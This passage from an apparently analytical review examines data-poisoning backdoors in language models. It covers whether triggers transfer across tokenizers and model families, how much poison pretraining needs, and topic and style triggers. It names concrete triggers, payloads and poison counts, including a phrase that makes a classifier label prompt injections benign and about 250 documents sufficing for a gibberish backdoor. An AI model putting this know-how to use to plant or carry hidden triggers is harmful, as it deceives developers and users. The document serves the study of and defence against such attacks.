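The study is useful because two of the three triggers worked despite several large differences between the models. GENERator has eight times as many parameters as Evo 2 and a different architecture. It was trained on genes from animals, plants, fungi and other eukaryotes, whereas Evo 2's training data also included bacteria and viruses. However, the experimenters adjusted the triggers' lengths to fit the six-letter blocks and used a different nullomer, with a different payload, in each model. The CTCF site is the best example of nearly the same trigger and payload working under both tokenizers.

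DNA differs from language in ways that limit the comparison. GENERator was trained on about 22 billion tokens, so each of its 4,096 blocks occurred more than 5 million times on average. A language model's vocabulary is much larger and contains many rare tokens. Text also has spaces and punctuation, where most tokenizers begin a new chunk, so an extra letter at the start of a sentence does not change every later token. DNA also has no counterpart to a topic or a writing style, so the study provides no evidence about semantic triggers.

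The TATA-box result suggests more generally that a rare string can contain very common tokens. But a backdoor can still work when its trigger ends in a common token, as it did in the next experiment, where the trigger was an English phrase ending in a digit.

### One English phrase in Qwen and Llama

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained the same backdoor into models from two families using LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights that change a model's behavior while its original weights stay fixed. The adapters taught the models to label prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. The trigger was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites a document in the RFC series of technical documents about the internet. The payload was labeling a prompt injection "benign".

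Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 100% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Lelle repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B with the same phrase, dataset and adapter settings, using three random seeds. The success rates were 88–97%, 72–90% and 27–30%, averaging 70.6%. Each range covers two evaluations of the same adapter that differed on a few test prompts. Llama adapters trained without poisoned examples mislabeled 1.1% of the triggered injections, so the phrase by itself had no such effect.

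The backdoor also worked in Llama with the exact trigger, but less reliably. Lelle also put other phrases before the test prompts, and the results were very different. The Llama figures below are for the two adapters with the higher success rates.

| Text before the prompt | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 90–97% |
| The trigger with altered capitals, spacing or punctuation | 98% | 69–74% |
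| A different RFC with a section number | 92% | 21–26% |
| A different technical standard with a section number | 20% | 43–48% |
| A legal or regulatory citation | 3% | 45–48% |
| Random rare words | 3% | 19–22% |

Qwen had learned to respond to "RFC", whatever number followed it, and Llama to "per". In the two Llama adapters, phrases that began with "per" had average success rates of 84% and 90%, against 6% and 10% for all other phrases. The one phrase that began with a capitalized "PER" reached only 5–8%. But "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a meaningless control, reached 85–90%, because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" so that its first token is the same "per" that opens the trigger. A common word such as "perhaps" may well have its own token, in which case it would probably not set off the backdoor in this way.

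Two developers who trained on these examples would therefore have ended up with different backdoors, even though both would pass a test with the original phrase. The Llama backdoor would also activate by accident. For example, someone who had never heard of RFCs could trigger it by beginning a prompt with "per our agreement".

Lelle leaves the cause of the difference open. Possible explanations include how each tokenizer splits the phrase, how common "RFC" and "per" were in each model's pretraining data, and whether a model gives more weight to the start of a prompt. The tokenizers may matter less than expected, because Meta and Alibaba both built their vocabularies on one that OpenAI had published. The two models therefore probably split the ordinary English parts of the phrase in much the same way. They treat digits differently, but neither backdoor depended on the digits.

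If no clean prompt opens with "per" or "RFC", the two predict the payload equally well, so the training examples also don't favor either one as the trigger. A model's earlier training could then determine which one it uses. This would explain why the same examples led to different backdoors, and the explanation would hold even if both models had the same tokenizer.

Lelle also kept the model and tokenizer fixed and changed the phrase, training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a longer trigger that imitated an administrator's authorization and consisted mostly of common English words. The average success rate over three seeds was 79%. This time the model did not rely on any single word. In one adapter, the exact phrase succeeded on 82% of the injections, and replacing the verb or the final code lowered this only to 78%. Putting the whole phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%, whereas capitalizing the RFC trigger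 had made no difference to Qwen when Lelle used 50 poisoned examples. So what a model learns from a lexical trigger depends on the phrase as well as the model.

### The same triggers in more model families

*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) kept the trigger and payload fixed and varied which training examples carried them. In one setting, the phrase "Current year: 2024." was meant to make a model refuse ordinary requests. With randomly chosen examples, the average attack success rate was 4% in LLaMA-3-8B and 16% in Kimi-K2.5, a much larger model. With examples selected for their effect on each model, the average rate was 72% in both, and 68% in SmolLM-360M, a much smaller model.

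The same short phrase could therefore serve as a trigger in three model families. The rates also show that a low success rate in a new model may be due to an unlucky choice of examples rather than a problem with the trigger. They can't be used to determine which family is more vulnerable, because the number of poisoned examples, the amount of clean data and the length of training also differed.

Muhamed and colleagues tested whether examples selected for LLaMA-3-8B would also work well in nine other models. For each model, they compared the best of ten selected sets with the best of ten random sets. The selected sets did better on six of the nine models when the payload was a refusal, six when it was compliance with a harmful request, and only four when it was a computer command.

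Muhamed and colleagues conclude that the properties that make examples effective partly carry over between architectures. The evidence is modest, because if selected and random sets were equally good, selected sets would still win six or more of nine comparisons about 25% of the time. The comparison also tests only the choice of examples, since the selected and random sets used the same trigger. A selected set could beat a random one even if both had low success rates, and a trigger could work well in a model where selection gave no advantage.

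### From a Llama teacher to a Mistral student

A backdoor can also reach another family through distillation. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) trained students to match the next-token probabilities of backdoored teachers. They first tested six published backdoors, using Llama 2 as both teacher and student. One backdoor could be activated by any of several triggers, and another by mentions of OpenAI. With the trigger present, the teachers answered between 10% and 93% of harmful requests, but none of the students answered more than 6%. A shared family and tokenizer were evidently not enough to transfer the backdoor. The researchers point out that the training prompts almost never contained the triggers, so the students had little chance to learn how the teachers reacted to them.

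De Muri and colleagues then tested their own backdoor, which required three particular tokens in the same prompt. The payload was a reply in French in one version and an answer to a harmful request in the other. The table gives the attack success rate and the false activation rate in the students.

| Teacher and student | French replies, with / without trigger | Harmful answers, with / without trigger |
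|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen 2.5 3B | 49.7% / 1.7% | 63.3% / 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 62.8% / 1.9% | 25.3% / 5.1% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 68.6% / 3.3% | 20.7% / 21.1% |

The French payload transferred from Llama to Mistral at least as well as it did within a model family, but the harmful payload did not transfer. Mistral answered about 21% of harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present, so it had not learned to connect harmful answers with the trigger. Distillation may have weakened Mistral's refusals in general, or Mistral may have refused less often to begin with. The success rate on triggered requests alone would have suggested that a weak backdoor had carried over.

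The two payloads also differ in how much they depend on a model's earlier training. A model trained to answer English questions in English rarely switches to French without a reason, so the untriggered rate is close to zero in every family. How often a model answers harmful requests depends heavily on its safety training, which varies between developers. An experiment that compares families using a harmful payload therefore partly measures differences in safety training.

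The French result shows that a student from another family can acquire a backdoor with a lexical trigger, but not that two developers' models would acquire it independently from the same web page. The Mistral student learned from the probabilities of a teacher that already had the backdoor, which requires some way of matching the two vocabularies. Poisoned documents provide neither a backdoored teacher nor its probabilities.

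### Poison fitted to one model

The tokenizer matters more when a method computes poisoned text for a particular model than when the text shows the trigger and payload openly. *Winter Soldier* is a method of the first kind, and its 2025 version reports no test of transfer to a different tokenizer. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90% when the target model used the matching tokenizer and below 12% when it did not.

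A signal that depends on a model's weights may not transfer to another model, even if the two share a tokenizer. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers acquired the same preference, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. The preference transferred only when teacher and student had the same base model or had started from closely related weights.

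The experiment involved a general preference rather than a backdoor, but it helps explain the results above. A student from a different family can learn from Llama to reply in French because both models' training data included French. Number sequences carry a preference only through small statistical traces of the model that produced them, and there is no reason to expect a model with different weights to respond to those traces in the same way. A poisoned document that depends on such traces should therefore be much less likely to affect several developers' models than one that shows a phrase followed by a behavior.

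### What else changes with the tokenizer

Switching from Qwen to Llama changes the tokenizer, but also the architecture, the pretraining data and the safety training, so a difference in results could come from any of them. Several experiments show how much the attack success rate can vary even when the tokenizer stays the same.

| What changed while the tokenizer stayed the same | Study | Attack success rate |
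|---|---|---|
| Size of Qwen 2.5, from 1.5B to 7B, with 5 poisoned examples | Lelle | 0% to 58% |
| Adapter rank, which sets the number of trainable weights, from 8 to 16 | Lelle | 53% to 100% |
| Which examples carried the trigger in LLaMA-3-8B | Muhamed and colleagues | From 3% to 80% |
| Training on all examples at once or in small batches | Muhamed and colleagues | 0% or up to 71% |

Qwen's 100% is 70 to 73 percentage points above the weakest Llama adapter's 27–30%. The two largest differences in the table are about as big, and the other two are 47 and 58 points. The result for adapter rank is especially relevant because, with 25 poisoned examples, Qwen had learned the backdoor fully at rank 16 but only halfway at rank 8. Llama may have needed a few more examples than Qwen, in which case small differences between seeds would decide whether an adapter learned the backdoor. Neither possibility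 requires the tokenizer to have an effect.

Changing the model family along with the tokenizer makes a trigger's failure harder to interpret than its success. A trigger that works in two families has survived every difference between them, including the tokenizer. The CTCF site in DNA and the RFC phrase in English are therefore both evidence that a lexical trigger can survive a change of tokenizer, even though the experimenters changed several things at once. If a trigger fails in the second family, the experiment alone can't show why it failed. The TATA box is a partial exception because the experimenters could examine token counts and predictions, but more than one explanation remains.

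No experiment in this section separates the causes by training models that differ only in their tokenizers, such as those of Altıntaş and colleagues, on the same number of poisoned documents. None trains two model families on the same poisoned documents with a topic or style as the trigger, so the evidence that a trigger can work across tokenizers comes almost entirely from fixed strings and particular words.

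## Pretraining experiments with rare strings

Most of the language-model experiments above planted a backdoor in a model that had already finished pretraining. A poisoned web page would enter during pretraining, mixed with billions or trillions of other tokens, and anything the developer did afterwards could weaken what the model had learned from it. Few experiments have studied this because training models from scratch is expensive. Those in this section all used strings that rarely occur in ordinary text.

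### The first OLMo experiments

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to poison pretraining and then follow the effects into a finished chatbot. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the architecture of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the corpus built for OLMo, and poisoned chats made up 0.1% of those tokens. They then fine-tuned the models into chatbots using example answers and pairs of better and worse answers.

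They trained separate models for three payloads. The first was gibberish, defined as text with a perplexity above 100 according to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This roughly means that Llama gave the average token a probability below 1%. After both stages of fine-tuning, the poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. On prompts without the trigger, these models did so no more often than unpoisoned models.

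The second payload was repeating the user's prompt, which could expose private instructions. When triggered, the 604-million-parameter model leaked slightly less of its prompts than an unpoisoned model given a handwritten request to reveal them. In the larger models, the trigger worked better than the handwritten request.

The third payload, answering harmful requests, did not measurably survive fine-tuning. But the trigger often made the answers incoherent, so the models had evidently learned to recognize the string. Anyone who measured only harmful answers would have missed this. A comparison between developers' models could go wrong in the same way if one model recognized the trigger but its safety training suppressed the payload.

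Zhang and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for gibberish from 0.1% to 0.0001% in tenfold steps. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

The poisoned chats imitated the formats of five other model families in plain text, whereas the OLMo chatbots that the researchers tested mark each speaker's turn with reserved tokens. The backdoor therefore did not depend on the trigger appearing in a familiar chat format, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know the developer's format. The experiment provides less evidence about tokenizers. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker wouldn't know the tokenizer either, but they did not compare different ones.

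### A count instead of a percentage

All the OLMo models were trained on the same amount of text, so a poisoning rate of 0.001% always meant about one million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the attack needs a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. The difference matters a great deal for large models, because a fixed share of a larger corpus requires more poisoned text.

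Souly and colleagues separated the two by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of text. They gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after a study of how to divide computing power between model size and training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

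The payload was again gibberish, and the trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the average perplexity of the outputs. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training.

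The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model was about as vulnerable as the smallest, even though the poisoned share of its data was about 22 times smaller. Halving or doubling the clean data also made little difference. The backdoor appeared after the models had read a similar number of poisoned documents, and this pattern was most consistent in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

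A rise in average perplexity doesn't give the attack success rate, though. Suppose normal outputs have a perplexity of 20 and gibberish has a perplexity of 2,020. The average would rise by 200 if only a tenth of the triggered outputs were gibberish. The result shows that the trigger had a strong effect in every model, but not what share of prompts it worked on.

The two studies nevertheless found that gibberish backdoors need roughly the same amount of poison, within a factor of ten, even though they used different strings and separately trained models. In the OLMo models, 100,000 poisoned tokens (0.0001% of the corpus) were not clearly enough, but one million were. In the later experiment, 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) failed and 250 documents (about 420,000) succeeded. The comparison is imprecise because Zhang and colleagues used shorter documents, changed the poisoning rate in large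 steps and tested the models after fine-tuning.

### What the near-constant count covers

The earlier dilution estimate, p = n/(n + m), helps explain why the amount of clean text mattered so little. If a corpus contains 250 poisoned occurrences of a string and two natural ones, the estimated payload probability is 99.2%. Doubling the clean text adds two more natural occurrences and lowers the estimate only to 98.4%. For a broad topic, by contrast, doubling the corpus would double the amount of poison needed for the same estimate. We would therefore expect a near-constant poison count for a string that almost never occurs naturally. The experiments do not show that the count also stays near-constant for a common word or a topic.

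They also give little evidence about the effect of data mixtures. Training on twice as much text from the same source changes the amount of clean data but not its composition. Another developer might include more program code or more languages, which could make the string more common. "SUDO" in angle brackets is rare, but "sudo" is an everyday command on Linux computers. A corpus with many computer manuals could contain more strings similar to the trigger, and a tokenizer might split the trigger into pieces that are common in such texts.

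Souly and colleagues tested a second payload by resuming the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. A trigger of three invented Latin-looking words was meant to make the model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack success rate again followed the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on. Results were similar whether they resumed training after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of the original 143,000 batches. In each case, four fully poisoned batches were enough for a high success rate.

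Four batches of 1,024 samples are about 4,100 samples, more than 16 times the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish. This doesn't prove that switching languages is harder to learn, because the researchers found that a model needs more poisoned samples when many are packed into the same batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. The required number of samples stays nearly constant only while the payload and the training procedure stay the same, which matters for the spread of a backdoor across developers and leaves no reason to treat 250 as a general threshold.

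Developers choose different learning rates, which set how strongly each batch changes the model. Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples to switch languages. An attack success rate above 80% took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at a learning rate 16 times lower.

Changing the amount of clean data had a much smaller effect in the same model. The researchers fitted an equation to the results,

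attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the total number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. According to this equation, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only about five. The corresponding equation for Pythia doesn't contain the size of the dataset at all. The researchers caution that other equations could fit equally well, so neither should be used to predict results for much larger datasets.

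A backdoor that forms during pretraining may disappear before users see the model. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model further on answering German questions in English, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. In the OLMo experiments, the gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning. These results don't directly conflict, because Pythia's further training countered the payload, while ordinary chat data doesn't specifically train a model not to produce gibberish after a rare string. Two developers could therefore end pretraining with the same backdoor, and only one of them release a model that still has it.

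### One of the same strings in OLMo-2

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) propose combining many experiments in a single training run because separate runs are expensive. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OLMo-2, the next generation of OLMo, on 210 billion tokens, mostly from the filtered web corpus DCLM-Baseline. The ten experiments together changed 1.8% of the training data, and one of them repeated two of the earlier backdoors.

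Bordt and Pawelczyk report that the trigger in the OLMo experiments was ten halfwidth ideographic full stops (U+FF61) in a row. For the backdoor that repeats the user's prompt, they used the same string and poisoned 0.1% of the data with it, as in the original. For the gibberish backdoor, they used ten ballot boxes (U+2610, an empty square used in checklists) and poisoned 0.01% of the data.

Both backdoors worked. With the first trigger, the model repeated significantly more of its prompts, and with the second it produced significantly more gibberish. Without the triggers, it behaved much like the original OLMo-2 model, which was not trained on the poisoned data. The original model did not respond to the triggers, so the strings had no such effect on their own. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested the model before any fine-tuning, so they replicated how the backdoors form but did not test whether they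 survive in a chatbot.

Ten experiments shared one model, so the other experiments could have strengthened or weakened the backdoors. To check, the researchers trained copies of a partly trained OLMo-2 model, each on the data from one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no sign that the experiments influenced one another, including in models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The checks lasted only 100 training steps, so they could have missed interactions that build up slowly.

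The number of tokens in a rare string depends on the tokenizer. Each of the two characters takes three bytes in UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text. A tokenizer that has neither character in its vocabulary and falls back on single bytes would turn a run of ten into 30 tokens. One with a token for the character would need ten, and one with tokens for longer runs would need fewer. NFKC is again the greater risk, because it would turn the halfwidth full stops into ordinary ones, which some people type in a row as an ellipsis.

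The halfwidth string has now worked in more than one model family. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reused it in models with the Qwen3 architecture, trained on the web corpus FineWeb.

### Gaperon and training on trillions of tokens

The pretraining experiments described so far trained models on at most about 300 billion tokens, far fewer than developers now use even for small models. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a more realistic scale. Gaperon is a family of open French and English models from the French research institute Inria, with 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. Inria trained the models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and included harmless backdoors for other researchers to study.

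Each model has two triggers, each made of three Latin words. One is meant to make the model switch from English to French and the other from English to German. The training data contained 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, spread throughout pretraining, and each sample appeared once. Godey and colleagues then tested the triggers in 1,000 web documents from a newer collection than the one used for training.

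| Model | Switches to French | Switches to German |
|---|---|---|
| Gaperon 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Gaperon 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Gaperon 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The success rates rose with model size, but the models of different sizes were also trained on different amounts of text. The German trigger worked almost as well as the French one, even though the developers had built the models mainly for French, English and code. The payload therefore didn't have to be one of the models' main languages. Godey and colleagues do not report how often the models switch languages without a trigger or after a similar phrase, so these results don't show how specific the triggers are.

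Godey and colleagues put the triggers' share of all tokens at between 0.000025% and 0.00005%, depending on the model. For corpora of 4 and 2 trillion tokens, that comes to about one million tokens in each case, or about 20 for each of the 51,200 poisoned samples. This is much too short for a document, so the published figures probably count only the triggers and not the surrounding text. If the samples averaged 1,000 tokens, poisoned text would make up between 0.0013% and 0.0026% of the data. Gaperon received about 100 times as many poisoned samples per trigger as the models of Souly and colleagues, so its lower published shares don't mean that it needed less poison.

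Gaperon provides evidence that trillions of clean tokens do not prevent a model from learning a rare trigger. It doesn't establish how few samples would have been enough for the model to learn one. Because the models are public, researchers have also looked for the circuits that respond to the triggers.

### How much several successes prove

The table lists the experiments and identifies their tokenizers by model family. The tokenizer entry for the OLMo experiments is inferred from the researchers' use of the official OLMo code.

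| Study | Tokenizer | Corpus | Parameters | Trigger | Amount of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Probably OLMo's | Dolma, 100 billion tokens | 604M to 7B | U+FF61, ten times | 0.1% of tokens; for gibberish, down to 0.0001% | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts after fine-tuning; clear effect from 0.001% |
| Souly and colleagues, from scratch | Not named | Not named, 6 to 260 billion tokens | 600M to 13B | "SUDO" in angle brackets | 100, 250 or 500 documents | Perplexity up by more than 200 with 250 or 500; failure with 100 |
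| Souly and colleagues, resumed training | Pythia's | The Pile | 6.9B | Three Latin-looking words | 0.1% to 5% of samples | Switch to German on nearly all triggered inputs after enough samples |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | OLMo-2's | OLMo-mix, 210 billion tokens | 1.5B | U+FF61 or U+2610, ten times | 0.1% and 0.01% of tokens | Significantly more repeated prompts and more gibberish |
| Godey and colleagues | Gaperon's | French, English and code, 2 to 4 trillion tokens | 1.5B, 8B and 24B | Two sequences of three Latin words | 25,600 samples per trigger | Switch to the intended language in 89.6% to 99.3% of cases |

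A rare string worked in every row, which would be surprising if such triggers depended on one particular tokenizer. But there are fewer unrelated tokenizers than rows, because Pythia and the first OLMo models both use versions of the tokenizer made for GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model. The unnamed tokenizer in the experiments from scratch could also be related to one of the others.

The research teams were also not fully independent. Bordt and Pawelczyk generated their poisoned data with the code from the OLMo study. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the data for Gaperon through a collaboration with Souly and two coauthors. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on the two earliest studies in the table. The backdoors are still real, but because the teams shared methods, the experiments cover fewer ways of writing a poisoned document than their number suggests, and poisoned documents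 written by other people might work less reliably.

Most rows also use different triggers, so they support only the claim that developers with different tokenizers can each end up with a backdoor that responds to some rare string. The best evidence on whether the same string would work for all of them comes from the halfwidth full stop. OLMo and OLMo-2 learned to repeat prompts after the same ten characters, at the same poisoning rate and from documents produced by the same code. Their tokenizers are different, since OLMo-2 replaced the GPT-NeoX vocabulary with one based on an OpenAI vocabulary. The corpus, model design and length of training changed too. The trigger still worked after all these changes, so the change of tokenizer cannot have been enough to stop it.

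That result is still compatible with a large tokenizer effect. At a rate of 0.1%, the OLMo-2 model read about 210 million poisoned tokens, 500 times as many as the 420,000 that were enough to make the 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish. The payloads differ, so the comparison is rough, but the OLMo-2 model probably saw far more poison than it needed. If one tokenizer made a trigger ten times harder to learn than another, both models might have learned it anyway. The same applies to Gaperon, with its 25,600 samples per trigger. An attack with only a few hundred documents would be much more likely to fail because of such a difference.

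None of these studies changed only the tokenizer while keeping the poisoned documents the same. To reveal a difference, such an experiment would have to use a number of poisoned documents close to the threshold, such as between 100 and 250, where the gibberish backdoor began to work. It could then measure how many documents the backdoor needs with each tokenizer, rather than only whether it works with more than enough.

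## Experiments with topics, styles and concepts as triggers

The experiments described so far used particular characters or words as triggers. Several teams have also planted backdoors with semantic triggers by fine-tuning existing models. It is harder to show that a model responds to what a prompt means rather than to a name or word that appears in every triggered prompt.

### How varied examples can teach a meaning

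Suppose 100 poisoned examples all ask about the same politician, but on different subjects, such as a health care plan, a speech or an election. A language model represents a text through internal features, which become active when the text has certain properties. Some features probably respond to this politician however a text refers to him, because the pretraining texts referred to him in many ways. Fine-tuning then links the payload to the features active in these examples.

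A toy model shows why this link can extend to new wordings. Every feature's weight starts at zero, and each poisoned example adds 1 to the weights of its active features. After 100 poisoned examples, the politician's feature has a weight of 100 because it was active in all of them, while the "health care" feature was active in one and has a weight of 1. A question about the politician's childhood then scores 100, even though no training example mentioned childhood, and a question about another politician's health care plan scores 1.

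However, the politician's surname is also a feature, and its weight also reaches 100 if it appears in every example. A question that names him then scores 200, while a question that describes him without the name, or one about an unrelated person with the same surname, scores 100. If the payload appears only at scores above 150, the trigger requires both the surname and the person, but either is enough if the threshold is 50.

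Real networks are much more complicated, but there is some evidence that backdoors use representations a model already has. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that the Gaperon triggers act partly through components that also represent the output language.

### A test that separates meaning from keywords

Two kinds of prompts can show whether a backdoor depends on meaning. If it does, it should activate on no-keyword prompts, which express the concept without its usual words, but not on keyword-only prompts, which use those words with another meaning. The table shows how this would work if the trigger were the programming language Python.

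| Prompt | If the model detects the meaning | If the model detects the word "Python" |
|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function that sorts a list. | Payload | Payload |
| Finish this function: def sort_list(items): | Payload | Normal answer |
| How often does a pet python need to eat? | Normal answer | Payload |
| What is the capital of Peru? | Normal answer | Normal answer |

Most studies use only prompts like those in the top and bottom rows, where both explanations predict the same results. Even a 100% attack success rate and a 0% false activation rate would not distinguish between them.

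A model that doesn't respond to the word "Python" might still respond to "def", which begins most Python functions, so experimenters have to vary the remaining cues too. A model may also fail on prompts without the keyword because it cannot identify the person described. Asking it to name the person would show whether it can.

### Topics

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiments with topics in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chatbot based on Llama, on 52,000 examples. In each experiment, 520 of the examples dealt with one topic and had subtly negative answers about it. They then asked the model 200 new questions about the topic and had ChatGPT judge the answers.

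| Topic | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, backdoored model | Negative answers, teacher told to be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

The teacher in the last column, which wrote the poisoned answers, was no more negative about Biden when directly instructed to be than the backdoored model was without instruction. Some questions ask only for a fact, such as whom Biden served under as vice president, and leave little room for a negative answer. The 44.5% therefore doesn't mean that the backdoored model missed the trigger in more than half of the questions.

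Yan and colleagues limited how much the test questions could overlap with the training questions, so their experiment shows that the backdoor works on newly worded questions about Biden. But their published examples of test questions contain his name, and the experiment therefore doesn't show that the backdoor would work without it.

In another experiment, the trigger was a request for Python code and the payload was an extra line in the program. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers to Java problems. The Python problems came from HumanEval, a benchmark that gives a model the beginning of a function to complete. Such problems usually don't need to name the language, so unless the instructions around them mentioned Python, this result may be partial evidence that the backdoor works without the word "Python".

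The Biden backdoor also worked in larger Alpaca models, with up to 65 billion parameters, and in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave negative answers to 29% of the questions, compared with 0.5% before poisoning. Das and colleagues repeated the experiments with all three topics in Llama 2 and had another model score the answers from 0 (not negative) to 1 (very negative). With 5% of the training data poisoned, the scores were 0.51 for OpenAI, 0.45 for Biden and 0.25 for abortion, compared with 0.13 for the clean model.

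Abortion was the hardest topic in both studies. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because the pretraining data contain so much discussion of it, whereas OpenAI was a fairly new subject. If so, the same poisoned examples could affect two developers' models differently because their pretraining data covered the topic differently.

### One public figure in four models

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, trained four models on the same small dataset. It paired 100 questions about a public figure, whom the paper does not name, with consistently negative answers, and 100 questions on unrelated subjects with balanced answers. The researchers tested each model on 100 further questions about the person's career, public statements, music and fashion, and on 100 control questions about other subjects. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

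| Model | Average rating, public figure | Average rating, controls | Negative answers about the public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 | 3.8 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 3.6 | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.3 | 3.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 2.4 | 3.4 | 73% |

The models come from several developers and use different tokenizers, so this is good evidence that one set of examples about a person can affect several model families. It is weaker evidence about what triggers the backdoor. Min and colleagues say the backdoor works without any lexical trigger, but they tested it with questions about a named person and report no test without the name, so the models may have learned to respond to the name alone.

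The controls also don't show how broad the trigger is. They cover unrelated subjects, so a model that had become negative about all musicians could pass them. The paper doesn't give a false activation rate either. It reports that 71% of Mistral's control answers were positive, but the remaining 29% could be neutral or negative.

Some of the negativity may also have predated the poisoning. Min and colleagues quote more favorable answers about the person from clean models, but they don't report how often clean models answered the 100 test questions negatively. In a separate test of clean models, they found that Llama 3.1 consistently framed the same person negatively.

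That separate test used RAVEN, a detection method that looks for a model that gives nearly the same answer every time while other models disagree. Across five clean models, RAVEN flagged 9 of 12 sensitive topics. Mistral, for example, always denied that there were valid philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccines. Min and colleagues call such cases semantic backdoors, but nobody is known to have planted them, and they could reflect how each developer trained its model. Because models can differ on a topic without any poisoning, an experiment that uses a topic as the trigger needs a clean version of every model for comparison.

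### Styles and languages

Qi and colleagues (2021) used writing style as a trigger in *Mind the Style of Text!*, rewriting texts in a chosen style to create poisoned examples. In *CL-Attack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this method on newer models, using biblical style. They fine-tuned each model on 4,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned.

| Model | Film reviews | Product reviews | Answering questions |
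|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 84.5% | 78.5% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 84.0% | 97.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 86.5% | 95.0% | 32.5% |

Biblical style therefore worked in both families, but much less reliably for answering questions than for classifying reviews. Some of the successes with reviews may not be due to the trigger. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) points out that rewriting a sentence in another style can change its correct label. If a favorable review becomes unfavorable, a model that labels it negative is correct, but the experimenter wrongly counts this as a backdoor success. Zheng and colleagues found that meaning changed most in product reviews, where the rewritten versions had a similarity of 0.68 to the originals (1 means the same content).

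The broadest test of styles is *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, which covers seven models from the LLaMA, Phi, DeepSeek and GPT series. Biblical style had an attack success rate of at least 97% and a false activation rate of at most 2.5% in every model evaluated, even on tasks outside the backdoor training. However, the attackers in this study control the training procedure. With ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, Shakespearean style had a success rate of at most 17% in LLaMA-3.1, 83 percentage points lower than with the attackers' own procedure.

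A style can also have keywords. The study's example of biblical style includes "shall" and "betwixt", and a model could rely on a few such words without recognizing the style. A no-keyword prompt would have the rhythm and sentence structure of the Bible but use modern vocabulary, and a keyword-only prompt might be a question about what "betwixt" means.

Zheng and colleagues tested something closer to this with their own trigger, a passage with a Chinese part, an English part and a German part, in that order. The attack success rate was 100% on all three tasks in Llama 3 and at least 91% in the two Qwen2 models. They then changed the passages and tested Llama 3 again:

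- With new wording from a different translation program, the success rate remained 100%.
- With one of the three languages replaced by another, it fell to 0%.
- With one language removed and the other two swapped, it also fell to 0%.

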